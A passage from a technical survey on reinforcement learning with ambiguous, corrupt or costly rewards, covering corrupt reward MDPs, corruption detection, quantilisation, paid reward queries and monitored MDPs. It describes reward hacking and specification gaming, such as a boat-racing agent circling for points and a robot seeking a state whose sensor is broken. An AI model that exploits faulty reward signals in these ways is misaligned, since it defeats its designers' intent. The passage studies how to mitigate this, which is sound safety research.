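for every state and action, with equality for the actions that are optimal under R₁ and for no others. Here Ψ(s) is the value of state s under R₂. A robot that never needs to pour water on the floor can therefore behave optimally without knowing whether a spill costs 0.2 or 5.

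That works only if the robot finds an optimal policy. If it still spills now and then, the size of the penalty affects how careful it should be. Skalse and colleagues note that practical algorithms may miss the best policy, so it may be wise to preserve the ranking of all policies. This is a much stricter requirement. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a theorem about two reward functions that never conflict, meaning that no change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. If the set of policies is rich enough, the two functions must rank all policies identically, unless one of them treats every policy as equally good. With a finite set of policies, the rankings can usually differ somewhat without creating a conflict.

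How much ambiguity remains also depends on the type of evidence. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers an expert who usually, but not always, takes the best action. No number of demonstrations from this expert can distinguish between rewards that differ only by potential shaping. If the reward depends only on the state, the demonstrations may determine it up to a constant, depending on the transitions. If actions had no effect on the next state, for example, the expert's choices would reveal nothing about the states' rewards.

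Comparisons between outcomes can leave a more harmful ambiguity. Suppose a person always ranks A above B and B above C. The returns could be 1, 0.9 and 0, or 1, 0.1 and 0. If the robot must choose between B and an even chance of A or C, it should take B in the first case and gamble in the second. Skalse and colleagues find that a person who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who never does. In a common model of such mistakes, the odds of preferring A to B are e to the power of the difference in their returns, so the person would pick A 52% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second. The robot can infer the size of the gap from these percentages, but only if people err in this way and it has enough data to measure the rates.

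A harmless ambiguity can become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose half of drooping plants revive after watering. One reward function gives 1 for a revival and 0 for a failure, and another gives 0 for a revival and 1 for a failure. Both average ½ per pour. If the robot's evidence reveals only these averages, it can't tell the two functions apart, but it doesn't need to in order to choose a policy. Then the owner buys hardier plants that revive 90% of the time, and the first function now averages 0.9 per pour while the second averages 0.1.

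Skalse and colleagues prove that such errors have no limit. Wherever the transition probabilities have changed, we can choose any new average rewards and find a reward function that produces them while still fitting the old averages exactly. For example, a reward of −3.875 for a revival and 4.875 for a failure still averages ½ for the old plants, but it makes a pour on the hardier plants worth −3. The theorem assumes that the reward depends on the outcome and that the evidence doesn't reveal the reward for each outcome separately. Evidence from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues are less hopeful about adding other types of evidence from the same environment, because most types seem to leave similar ambiguities.

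### Rewards that may be wrong everywhere

An agent that receives a number at every step can be just as stuck as the one in Kosoy's example if the numbers may be wrong. Everitt and colleagues model this as a *corrupt reward MDP*. It is an ordinary MDP with rewards between 0 and 1 that depend only on the state, plus a corruption function C for each state that turns the true reward into the observed one:

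R̂(s) = C_s(R(s))

C_s leaves the true reward unchanged in a state with a working sensor, but turns every true reward into 1 in the shower that short-circuits the house robot's sensor. C_s is the same on every visit, so each state's error is fixed. The errors need not be small, independent or zero on average. The model also covers badly chosen rewards. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game got a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race.

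The agent knows which environments are possible but not which one it is in. Everitt and colleagues judge it by its worst-case regret, the largest regret it would have in any possible environment. They prove, in a "No Free Lunch" theorem, that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each world with its opposite. Take any world with true reward R and corruption C, and construct a second one with the same transitions and

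R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s) and C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x)

The best states in the first world are the worst in the second, but the agent observes the same rewards in both because C⁻_s(1 − R(s)) = C_s(R(s)). It therefore has the same experiences in both worlds and behaves the same way.

Let G be the total true reward that a policy expects to earn in t steps in the first world. In the second, each step earns 1 minus what it would have earned in the first, so the total is t − G. If M and m are the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn in the first world, the highest in the second is t − m. The policy's regrets are then

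first world: M − G

second world: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

These regrets add up to M − m whatever the policy is, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the largest regret any policy can have in the first world. Choosing the first world to be the one where M − m is largest completes the proof.

Suppose the house robot divides 100 steps between standing in the shower, where it reads a reward of 1, and baking cakes, where it reads 0. The readings are either correct or reversed. Spending 80 steps in the shower gives a regret of 20 if they are correct and 80 if they are reversed. Spending 50 steps on each gives a regret of 50 either way, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret.

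The theorem is unsurprising, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, because allowing every possible corruption removes any connection between the observed and true rewards. An agent can cope with even adversarial errors if they occur at random times. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) adapts Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the values Q(s, a) from experience, to a setting where each reward has a fixed probability of being replaced by one that an adversary chose. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) also allows false readings of the next state. If the adversary controls 10% of the rewards, 1,000 visits to a state still yield about 900 genuine ones, and the median of all 1,000 would stay close to the truth even if the false ones were enormous. In a corrupt reward MDP, corruption depends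 on the state, so all 1,000 readings from a corrupt state are false.

### Why a few corrupt states can be enough

Most sensors work most of the time, so Everitt and colleagues next consider a much easier problem. Some states may be safe, such as a laboratory where engineers have checked the equipment. At most q of the other states, which they call risky, are corrupt. The agent can reach any state and stay there indefinitely. For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

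They then introduce a Bayesian agent that knows rewards may be corrupt. It assigns a prior probability to each possible world, uses the readings only as evidence and chooses the policy with the highest expected true reward. If it concludes that the shower is probably corrupt, it stays out. Even so, Everitt and colleagues construct a set of worlds in which its worst-case regret per step approaches

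1 − 1/|S_risky|

where |S_risky| is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, this is 0.99 out of a possible 1, no better than an agent that simply maximises the observed reward.

In the construction with ten risky states, their readings are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Every safe state is worth 0.1, the agent can reach any state in one action, and up to two states may be corrupt. After visiting them all, the agent settles on the state with the highest expected true reward. If it distrusts the highest readings, it might choose the state that reads 0.8. The same readings could come from a world where that state is really worth 0.1, the state that reads 0.1 is really worth 1, and every other reading is correct. This world has only two corrupt states and still has plentiful reward. The agent would make the same choice there and earn 0.1 per step forever, while an informed agent would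 earn 1.

The argument requires at least two possible corrupt states and a prior that leads to a single favourite state for some set of readings, as nearly all priors do. It also assumes that the agent can learn about a state's reward only by visiting it, which rules out decoupled feedback. Most importantly, it concerns the worst case. The agent may have had good reason to think the bad world very unlikely, and if its prior is accurate, no other agent does better on average. The result matters when designers can't be confident that the prior is accurate, or when the states that attract the agent are especially likely to be corrupt.

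### Corruption that stands out

The No Free Lunch theorem no longer applies if the designers can rule out enough possible worlds. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) does this by assuming that the true reward changes gradually between nearby states, while corruption appears as a spike.

Let d(s, s′) be a distance between states, scaled so that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than d. If two readings differ by more than that, at least one is wrong. To find out which, we can add up each state's excess differences from all the others:

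V(s) = ∑ max(0, |R̂(s) − R̂(s′)| − d(s, s′))

where the sum runs over the other states s′. A sound state conflicts only with corrupt ones, while an isolated corrupt state conflicts with many of its neighbours. Here is an example with five cells in a row, each 0.1 from the next:

| Cell | True reward | Observed reward | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
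| 4 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Cell 3 has by far the largest total, and removing it brings all the others to zero. Its neighbours also limit its true reward. Cell 2 limits it to between 0.35 and 0.55, and cell 4 to between 0.45 and 0.65, so it must lie between 0.45 and 0.55. In the paper's experiments in two simple gridworlds, the detection algorithm found the corrupt states, and the agent learned the optimal policy despite them.

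Smoothness alone would not be enough, because if R changes gradually, so does 1 − R, and the opposite world remains possible. The designers must also assume that corrupt states conflict with the others more than sound states do. This assumption fails if a whole group of neighbouring sensors drifts together, because their errors then vary gradually from one state to the next. It can also fail if the designers choose a poor measure of distance. For example, watering a dry fern earns 1 and pouring water on the floor beside it earns −0.2. A floor plan would place these two states close together, so the fern's correct reward could look corrupt.

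A weaker assumption is that the observed reward is right on the whole. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) studies observed rewards that correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy encounters. Even when the correlation is high, the observed reward can be badly wrong in some states. Suppose the reference policy visits 1,000 states equally often, their true rewards are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and every observed reward is correct except in the worst state, where it is 1. The correlation is still about 0.99, but an agent that maximises the observed reward may seek out that state. An existing method that discourages departures from the reference policy guarantees a minimum change in true reward, but according to the paper this guarantee is weak when the observed reward is chosen adversarially.

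### Choosing at random among high readings

The Bayesian agent fails because it settles on one predictable state, which may be corrupt. *Quantilisation* avoids this by choosing at random among several good options. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a program that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market without considering whether it causes a crash.

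In Everitt and colleagues' version, the agent first visits every state. It then picks one uniformly at random from the N states whose observed reward is at least δ, and stays there. At most q of these N states are corrupt, and in the worst case those have a true reward of zero. The others have a true reward of at least δ, so the expected true reward per step is at least δ(1 − q/N).

Because reward is plentiful, at least (1 − δ)|S| of the states are worth δ or more, where |S| is the total number of states and we assume that none is known to be safe. If all these states are on the list, the guaranteed reward is at least

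δ(1 − q/((1 − δ)|S|))

Corruption may have kept some of them off the list by lowering their readings. But each lowered reading uses up one of the q errors, leaving fewer to inflate the readings of bad states, so the bound still holds.

Raising δ excludes mediocre states but shortens the list, which makes a corrupt state a likelier pick. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise, δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), and substituting it gives

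average regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

With one corrupt state in 100, the best threshold is 0.9. At least ten states are then on the list, and at least nine in ten of those are sound, so the expected reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the regret at most 0.19. Other thresholds give weaker guarantees:

| δ | Minimum number of good states | Guaranteed expected reward | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
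| 0.50 | 50 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The result for the Bayesian agent requires at least two corrupt states. With two corrupt states out of 100, the quantiliser's regret is at most 0.26, compared with 0.99 for the Bayesian agent. The 0.26 is a bound on the average over the quantiliser's random choice of state, and if it picks a corrupt state, it stays there permanently.

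Everitt and colleagues concede that randomising would not help if the corrupt states were scattered at random. It helps when the corrupt states are the ones a maximising agent would choose, as in the shower and boat race examples.

What the agent randomises also matters. In one of the paper's examples, a single action leads to a sound state with a true reward just under 1, and many others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Common exploration methods choose some actions at random, so they mostly lead to the corrupt state. A quantiliser instead chooses at random between the two states, so it picks the sound state half the time.

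Most agents can't earn reward by staying in one state, so Everitt and colleagues extend the method to policies that collect reward from many states. The agent must choose among policies that draw their rewards from different states, since choosing among many policies that all lead to the same broken sensor would offer no protection. This version is impractical because it requires an estimate for every possible policy, and its guarantee is weak if the agent spends most of its time travelling.

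### How quantilisers perform in experiments

Everitt and colleagues tested quantilisation on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The researchers compared quantilisation with ordinary Q-learning and with softmax Q-learning, which chooses actions with higher estimated values more often. Each agent ran 100 times for a million steps. The table shows the average true reward per step, and its last row shows what an agent would earn by choosing evenly among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

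| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Even choice (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Q-learning observed an average reward of 0.92, so it could not tell from its observations that it was earning almost no true reward. The quantilisers did much better with two or four goal tiles, though their results varied widely from run to run. With one goal tile, they did worse than expected from the method's definition. All three thresholds admit the same two tiles, yet at δ = 0.8 the agent must have spent nearly all its time on the corrupt one, which would not happen if it chose evenly between them. The experiment also doesn't test the regret bound,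 because the bound assumes plentiful reward and most of the tiles are worth only 0.1.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, studies quantilisers that learn from human demonstrations. The agent ranks the demonstrations by observed reward and imitates, for example, the top 10%, so it takes any action at most ten times as often as the demonstrators did. If their behaviour causes hidden damage of 0.02 on average, the agent's causes at most 0.2. This guarantee requires that the observed reward err only by overstating the true reward. If it may understate the true reward by any amount, either pure imitation or pure maximisation has a better guarantee.

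Carey compared the methods in three simulations with misleading rewards. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards, and the agent that maximised this reward fell over. The quantilisers earned more true reward than the maximising agents in all three simulations. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, and only when they copied the top 1% of demonstrations. In the other two, they did somewhat worse than imitation. Much of the protection may therefore have come from the demonstrations.

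*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that using demonstrations also leaves open which behaviour to trust as a starting point. It cautions that stricter selection seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. In the example above, going from the top 10% to the top 1% raises the limit on hidden damage from 0.2 to 2.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doesn't expect the safety gained from a quantiliser to justify the lost performance, because a quantiliser holds back everywhere, including where the observed reward is correct. The size of the loss depends on the task. In the boat race, circling in the lagoon scored only about 20% more than winning, so Everitt and colleagues estimate that a quantiliser could give up about a fifth of its observed reward and choose from a wide range of winning routes.

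## Paying to find out the reward

A quantiliser can't check a suspicious reward, but in many tasks someone could pay to check it. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes a medical trial of two cheap treatments in which having doctors evaluate each additional patient costs £5,000. After 200 patients, the average results of the two treatments are almost equal. At some point another evaluation isn't worth £5,000, but a standard bandit algorithm ignores that cost.

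*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) adds the cost to the model. At each step, the agent chooses an action and decides whether to *query* its reward at a fixed cost c. If it doesn't query, it receives ⊥ instead. The agent tries to maximise its total true reward, observed or not, minus its query costs, so its regret also includes those costs. It can query only the action it is taking, and it sees the reward immediately.

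### What one more query is worth

Suppose the watering robot is comparing two plant foods, each of which either works or fails on a given seedling. It has paid for 20 results on each. Food A worked 12 times and food B 10 times. One more success for B would raise its success rate to 11/21, or 0.52, which is still below A's 0.60. One more failure for A would lower its rate to 0.57, still above B's 0.50. No single result can change the robot's choice, so a robot that considers only the next result will value it at zero and stop paying for results. But 20 more results might well change its choice. Krueger and colleagues note that greedy strategies stop too early for this reason.

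An exact calculation must cover every combination of successes and failures that the agent could see across all the arms. With K arms and n rounds, the number of combinations is on the order of n^(2K), or about 10⁴⁸ for six arms and 10,000 rounds. The agent also can't simplify the calculation by scoring each arm separately, because the choice between two arms can depend on the value of a third.

In the bandit problem, if querying isn't worthwhile now, it won't be worthwhile later, because the agent will know no more than it does now and will have fewer rounds left in which to use the answer. The best strategy is therefore to query for a while and then stop for good, and the only difficulty is deciding when to stop.

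Krueger and colleagues propose the *mind-changing cost heuristic*. The agent estimates how many queries in a row it would take for the second-best arm to catch up with the current best arm. It keeps querying while the cost of that many queries is less than α times the regret it expects from committing to the current best arm, where α is a constant set by the designer. For example, with a query cost of c = 2 and an estimate of 30 queries, the agent keeps querying only if α times its expected regret is more than 60. In simulations with 10,000 rounds and query costs of 2 and 50, the heuristic never quite beat the best alternative, but its performance held up better than the alternatives' when the query cost changed.

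### Why paid feedback slows learning

A rough calculation shows how many queries an agent should buy. After n queries, its estimates are off by about 1/√n, so it loses about that much reward per round by choosing the wrong arm. Over T rounds, its total loss is about

cn + T/√n

The first term is the fees and the second is the reward lost through mistakes. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives c = T/(2n^(3/2)), and so

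n = (T/2c)^(2/3)

At this point the mistakes cost exactly twice as much as the fees. The total is 3cn, or about 1.9 × c^(1/3)T^(2/3). For T = 16,000 and c = 1, the best number of queries is 400:

| Queries | Fees | Loss from mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1,600 | 1,700 |
| 400 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 16,000 | 16,000 | 126 | 16,126 |

In an ordinary bandit, the loss grows only as √T, which is about 126 here. Krueger and colleagues attribute the difference to arms that are nearly equal. If two plant foods differ by 0.01 in mean reward, telling them apart takes on the order of 10,000 trials. An ordinary bandit algorithm loses at most 0.01 per trial, or 100 in total. At a price of 1 per result, observing the rewards from those trials costs 10,000.

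Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (2023), prove that no algorithm can improve on the growth rate c^(1/3)T^(2/3). In their proof, the arms are coins that pay 1 for heads, and all are fair except one, which has a slight bias chosen to make the problem as hard as possible. For T = 16,000 and c = 1, the biased coin lands heads about 52% of the time. An agent needs on the order of 630 observed tosses, at 1 each, to find it. An agent that never finds it loses 0.02 per round, or about 320 in total.

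Their simplest algorithm, Fixed-N, runs an ordinary bandit algorithm for n rounds, querying the reward each time, and then continues without further queries. If the original algorithm's regret after n rounds is at most K√n, the best n is (TK/2c)^(2/3). This grows at the right rate, but the constant K can be large. In the experiments with k arms, K was 8√(k log(Tk/δ)), where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For two arms, 10,000 rounds, c = 1 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 3,500 queries, compared with about 290 if K were 1.

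Fixed-N also buys the same number of rewards whether the arms are far apart or nearly equal. A second algorithm, Worth-it-Width, stops buying early in both cases. It commits to an arm once it has identified the better one or has determined that the gap is too small to justify the cost of finding out. This threshold is (c/T)^(1/3), up to constant and logarithmic factors, because below it, playing the worse arm for the rest of the run loses less than it would cost to identify the better one.

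The third method, Delta Max Regret, estimates how much one more answer would lower an upper bound on all future regret, and queries if the reduction exceeds c. Unlike the other two, it can query in situations where the answer is worth the cost and skip the rest. Tucker and colleagues tested it on records from Yahoo's front page, where the algorithm chose one of 20 articles for each visitor. It earned as much per visitor as a linear model trained on all the data with no query cost. Fixed-N did poorly because it queried too often. In simpler tests with two arms, neither Delta Max Regret nor the mind-changing heuristic was always better. The heuristic committed earlier and more often to the wrong arm, which did little harm in short runs with similar arms but much more in long runs with clearly different arms.

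T^(2/3) is a worst-case rate. When there is a fixed gap Δ between the best arm and the rest, about log(T)/Δ² queries are enough to find the best arm. For a gap of 0.5 and 16,000 rounds, that is about 39 queries, ignoring constants. *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) shows that one algorithm can do better on easy problems and keep the worst-case guarantee. The learner sees some information before each round, such as who the user is, and can pay to see the reward of any arm, including arms it doesn't play. With K arms and d features, its regret grows as (cKd)^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to logarithms, even if an adversary fixes the sequence of rewards in advance. If the reward function stays the same and each situation has a clear best arm, the regret grows only logarithmically with T. The proofs assume that the learner knows exactly how often each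 situation arises.

If rewards drift over time, the agent can't do all its querying at the start, because it would have no way to notice later that the arm it preferred had become the worst. *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) studies this case with a fixed budget of B queries instead of a price per query. It compares the agent with the arm that is best in each round, which may keep changing.

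### Separate tables for loss and feedback

Paying to observe rewards is one case of a more general problem called *partial monitoring*. In each round, the learner picks an action and the environment picks an outcome. One table gives the loss for each combination of action and outcome, and another gives what the learner sees. The learner knows both tables but sees only the entry from the second. In the game below, the robot meets a new pot each round and doesn't know whether the soil is dry. It can pour, skip the pot, or use its turn to probe the soil.

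| Action | Loss if dry | Loss if wet | Sees if dry | Sees if wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour | 0 | 1 | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| Skip | 1 | 0 | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| Probe | 1 | 1 | "dry" | "wet" |

If 60% of the pots are dry, pouring loses 0.4 per round on average and skipping loses 0.6. The robot can find this out only by probing, which loses 1 every time. Finite games fall into four classes, and small changes to this game produce an example of each. The regrets below leave out constants and logarithms.

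| Class | Change to the game | Regret | For T = 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Pouring on wet soil has no loss | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | Pouring shows whether the soil was dry | √T | 126 |
| Hard | None | T^(2/3) | 635 |
| Hopeless | The robot has no probe | T | 16,000 |

*On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) distinguishes easy games from hard ones by how much reward the learner gives up to get information, which is a little in easy games and a lot in hard ones. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) gives the formal test, which depends on two kinds of observability. In a *globally observable* game, the learner can compare any two actions that might be best, though it may have to play a bad action to do so. In a *locally observable* game, it can compare two closely competing actions using only actions that are about as good. Easy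 games are locally observable, hard games are only globally observable, and hopeless games are neither.

It took researchers some time to establish that no game falls between the four classes. According to *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012), Piccolboni and Schindelhauer proved in 2001 that every game is either hopeless or has regret of at most order T^(3/4), and later work lowered this bound to T^(2/3). *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) sorted nearly all games with two outcomes into the four classes, and *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the classification for all finite games.

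A bandit with K arms has 2K actions in this scheme if the agent must pay to see rewards, since it can play each arm with or without a query. Krueger and colleagues place this problem in the hard class because playing an arm with a query is always worse than playing it without one, yet an agent that never queries learns nothing. The classification depends only on how regret grows with T, and they point out that algorithms designed for partial monitoring ignore the size of the query cost c. But an agent that pays £5,000 per query needs to behave very differently from one that pays £5.

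### Queries in a sequence of decisions

In an MDP, the agent must also decide where to query. Some rewards don't matter because the agent will collect them whatever it does. If the robot has to cross the hall to reach any plant, the reward for crossing it can't affect its choice of plant. The agent also learns the transitions without querying, so it may be worth waiting to query rewards until it has explored enough to know which states it can avoid.

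Krueger and colleagues estimate the value of knowing each reward by comparing two agents in simulation, one that knows it and one that doesn't. The number of queries for a state and action is then

N(s, a) = k × E × VOI / c

where VOI is that value per episode, E is the number of episodes left and k sets how eager the agent is to query. If a reward is worth 0.01 per episode, 4,096 episodes remain, c = 10 and k = 1, the agent should query it about four times. This worked well in a Y-shaped environment where most states were unavoidable. In a simple chain of ten states, a method that chose one query limit for all states did better, because the value-based agents earned more but spent too much on queries. When queries were expensive, an agent that never queried also did remarkably well in the chain, probably because the task was hard and the agent's prior was optimistic.

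Schulze and Evans show that several standard exploration methods never query. An optimistic agent assumes that uncertain rewards are high and plans as if this were certain, so it has no reason to query. Thompson sampling draws one plausible environment at random and plans as if it were the true one, so it doesn't query either. Q-learning compares "pour" with "pour and pay", finds that the second is always worse by c, and learns to avoid it.

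To plan queries, the agent has to consider that it will know more later. Schulze and Evans do this by making the agent's beliefs part of the state. A query subtracts c from the agent's total reward and moves the agent to a new belief, while ⊥ leaves its belief about the reward unchanged. The result is an ordinary but huge planning problem. They search it with BAMCP, which repeatedly samples an environment from the agent's beliefs, simulates a possible future and records the results in a tree.

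BAMCP queried far too little. Beyond the search tree, it estimates the value of a future by letting a simple Q-learner act. This Q-learner trains only on rewards the agent has already observed, not on those revealed by simulated queries. Simulated queries therefore seem worthless, so the agent makes no real ones and the Q-learner never improves. In BAMCP++, a revised version, the Q-learner also learns from simulated rewards, and the search averages several simulations before it rules out a query.

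The first test was a bandit with two arms that gave a reward 20% and 80% of the time and a query cost of 0.5. BAMCP did little better than choosing at random. In runs of more than 15 rounds, BAMCP++ came close to the return of an agent that knew the better arm and was charged for three queries. In shorter runs, a query is worth its cost only if the agent then makes almost no mistakes, which happens in few simulated futures. With 15 rounds, the search still wrongly rated not querying above querying after 100,000 simulations.

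The table shows average returns in larger tests. The "first N" agent is a Q-learner that queries each action the first N times it takes that action in a given state. In the "late fork", the agent makes its only choice at the end of a fixed path. In the "early fork", it chooses at the start, so all later rewards matter. In either fork, it can earn at most 1 per episode.

| Test | BAMCP++ | First N | Mind-changing cost |
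|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random MDPs | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Late fork, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.6 | 25.7 |
| Late fork, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 45.2 | 42.1 |
| Early fork, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Early fork, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

Tree search did best on the random MDPs and worst on the longest early fork, where it had to plan over 250 steps with the same number of simulations as before. The simple rule did so well partly because all the rewards were about equally noisy, so one value of N worked for all of them. Schulze and Evans expect it to do worse where some rewards vary far more than others.

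### Choosing which recorded steps to label

Recent work considers agents that have plenty of recorded experience but few observed rewards. Such an agent can pay to see the reward for any recorded step, not only the current one.

In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) reveal the rewards for only B states, replace the rest with zero or the lowest possible reward, and train a policy on the result. Testing every set of B states is practical only in tiny problems, since there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 states from 100. Adding one state at a time, always picking the one that helps most, takes at most about 2,000 trials in that example and often does nearly as well. But each trial requires measuring how well a policy performs, which may also be expensive. The most useful rewards were those along the best routes and those that help the agent get back to a good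 route after a mistake.

Zhang, Chaudhari and Castro da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, keep the purchased rewards and train a reward model on them to predict the rest. They prove a two-part bound on the resulting policy's regret. One part depends on the recorded transitions, which labels cannot change. The other depends on the reward model's uncertainty in the states that the best policy would visit. An agent should therefore ignore uncertainty in states that a good policy never visits.

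Since the best policy is unknown, their method, SURE, scores each recorded step by

ρ × σ²/(1 + σ²)

where σ² measures the reward model's uncertainty and ρ estimates how likely the step is to lead to states that currently look valuable. The table gives the percentage of states that each method had to label to reach 95% of the return available with every reward. The first two tasks are mazes, and HalfCheetah is a simulated running robot.

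| Method | Medium maze | Large maze | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURE | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0.71% |
| Uncertainty only | 1.96% | 2.79% | 2.49% |
| ρ only | 1.46% | 2.51% | 4.10% |
| Random choice | 2.25% | 2.88% | 7.06% |

In HalfCheetah, 0.71% is roughly 1,400 labels out of 200,000. SURE's advantage over random choice there appears only near the top of the range of returns. To reach 80% of the full return, SURE needed 0.30% of the labels and random choice needed 0.36%, so a designer who could accept that return would gain little from choosing the labels carefully.

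### When finding out the reward takes an experiment

So far, each query has had a fixed cost and given an immediate answer. Kosoy considers rewards that the agent can estimate only by running an experiment, which may take many steps and disturb what it measures. In one example, a machine makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to look in, but this makes the tools in the box move wildly and ruins the paperclips. The machine therefore has to work with the shutter closed most of the time.

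Kosoy's definition starts from the *instrumental state*, which gives the probability of every observation the agent could make after every sequence of actions it could take. Two situations that give the same probabilities are the same instrumental state. An *instrumental reward function* assigns a reward to each of these states. The reward must vary continuously with the state, and an even mixture of two states must have the average of their rewards. The averaging condition is included because no experiment can distinguish the mixture from a coin toss between the two states.

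Kosoy proves that this definition is equivalent to one based on experiments. Suppose an experiment is certain to end, and each possible record of it has a score within fixed limits. The expected score, as a function of the state in which the experiment began, is then an instrumental reward function. Conversely, for every instrumental reward function with values between 0 and 1, there is an experiment whose expected score equals the reward. The score from a single run may be far off, since scores can range from −2 to 2. It estimates the reward before the experiment started, which for the box means before the shutter opened.

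Kosoy's main regret bound assumes that the agent can see which state it is in but not the reward for that state. For example, a robot might have to sort gold and silver balls into bins by weight. It can see every ball's colour and position, but it doesn't know which metal is heavier, so it can't tell whether a ball is in the right bin. It can find out by weighing some of the balls, and what it learns applies to the rest.

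As γ approaches 1, the agent's regret per step is at most a constant times

∛[(τ + t)(D₁ + 1)(D₂ + 1)(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ))]

- t is the longest time that the experiment is expected to take.
- τ is the most reward that the agent can lose by being in a bad state instead of a good one, so it limits the damage from an experiment that leaves things in a mess.
- D₁ measures how quickly the number of distinguishable reward functions grows as the agent measures rewards more precisely.
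- D₂ reflects how many states can still surprise the agent after it has learned the rewards of others. It is small for the balls, because weighing a few reveals the rest.
- 1 − γ is the inverse of the effective horizon H, the number of steps over which rewards matter. With γ = 0.999, H is 1,000.
- The logarithm grows slowly with H and has little effect.

The cube root comes from the same compromise as before. Kosoy's agent alternates between stretches of normal work, in which it follows the best policy for a randomly drawn hypothesis, and interludes in which it runs the experiment. With n experiments over the horizon, the total loss is roughly

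(τ + t)n + H√(D₁D₂ ln H / n)

This has the same form as cn + T/√n, with τ + t replacing c as the loss per query. The lowest total grows as H^(2/3), apart from the logarithm, so dividing by H gives a loss per step that shrinks as H^(-1/3). Raising γ from 0.999 to 0.999999, for example, makes the bound about eight times smaller.

The formula leaves out a term that shrinks faster but depends on how hard the transitions are to learn, and Kosoy warns that this term may be large in practice. The bound also requires τ to be finite, so it does not cover irreversible harm. If the robot can judge an orchid's health only by digging it up, which kills it, the theorem gives no guarantee. The agent must also know from the start which experiment to run, unlike an agent that has to learn how to operate its monitor.

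## Exploring when the reward is visible only under some conditions

The simplest way for an agent to find out a reward is to accept a fixed penalty and see the reward immediately. Often it has to do more. The watering robot, for example, may need to wait until its owner is in the room, or charge a camera and point it at the right pot. Whether it sees a reward then depends on conditions that change over time and are partly under its control, so it has to plan how to see rewards as well as how to earn them.

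### The environment and the monitor

A monitored MDP describes such a task as two linked decision processes. The *environment* is an ordinary MDP, such as the room with its plants. The *monitor* has states, actions and rewards of its own. Its state might record whether the camera is on and how much charge it has, its actions might include switching the camera on, and its reward might be −0.2 for each step that the camera runs. At every step, the agent sees both states and chooses an action for each process. In the definition given by Parisi and colleagues, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

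∑ γᵗ(rᵉ + rᵐ)

where rᵉ is the environment's reward at step t and rᵐ is the monitor's. The agent always sees rᵐ. In place of rᵉ, it receives whatever the monitor shows, which may be ⊥. Asking for a reward at a fixed cost is the special case in which the monitor has one state and two actions, "ask" and "don't ask".

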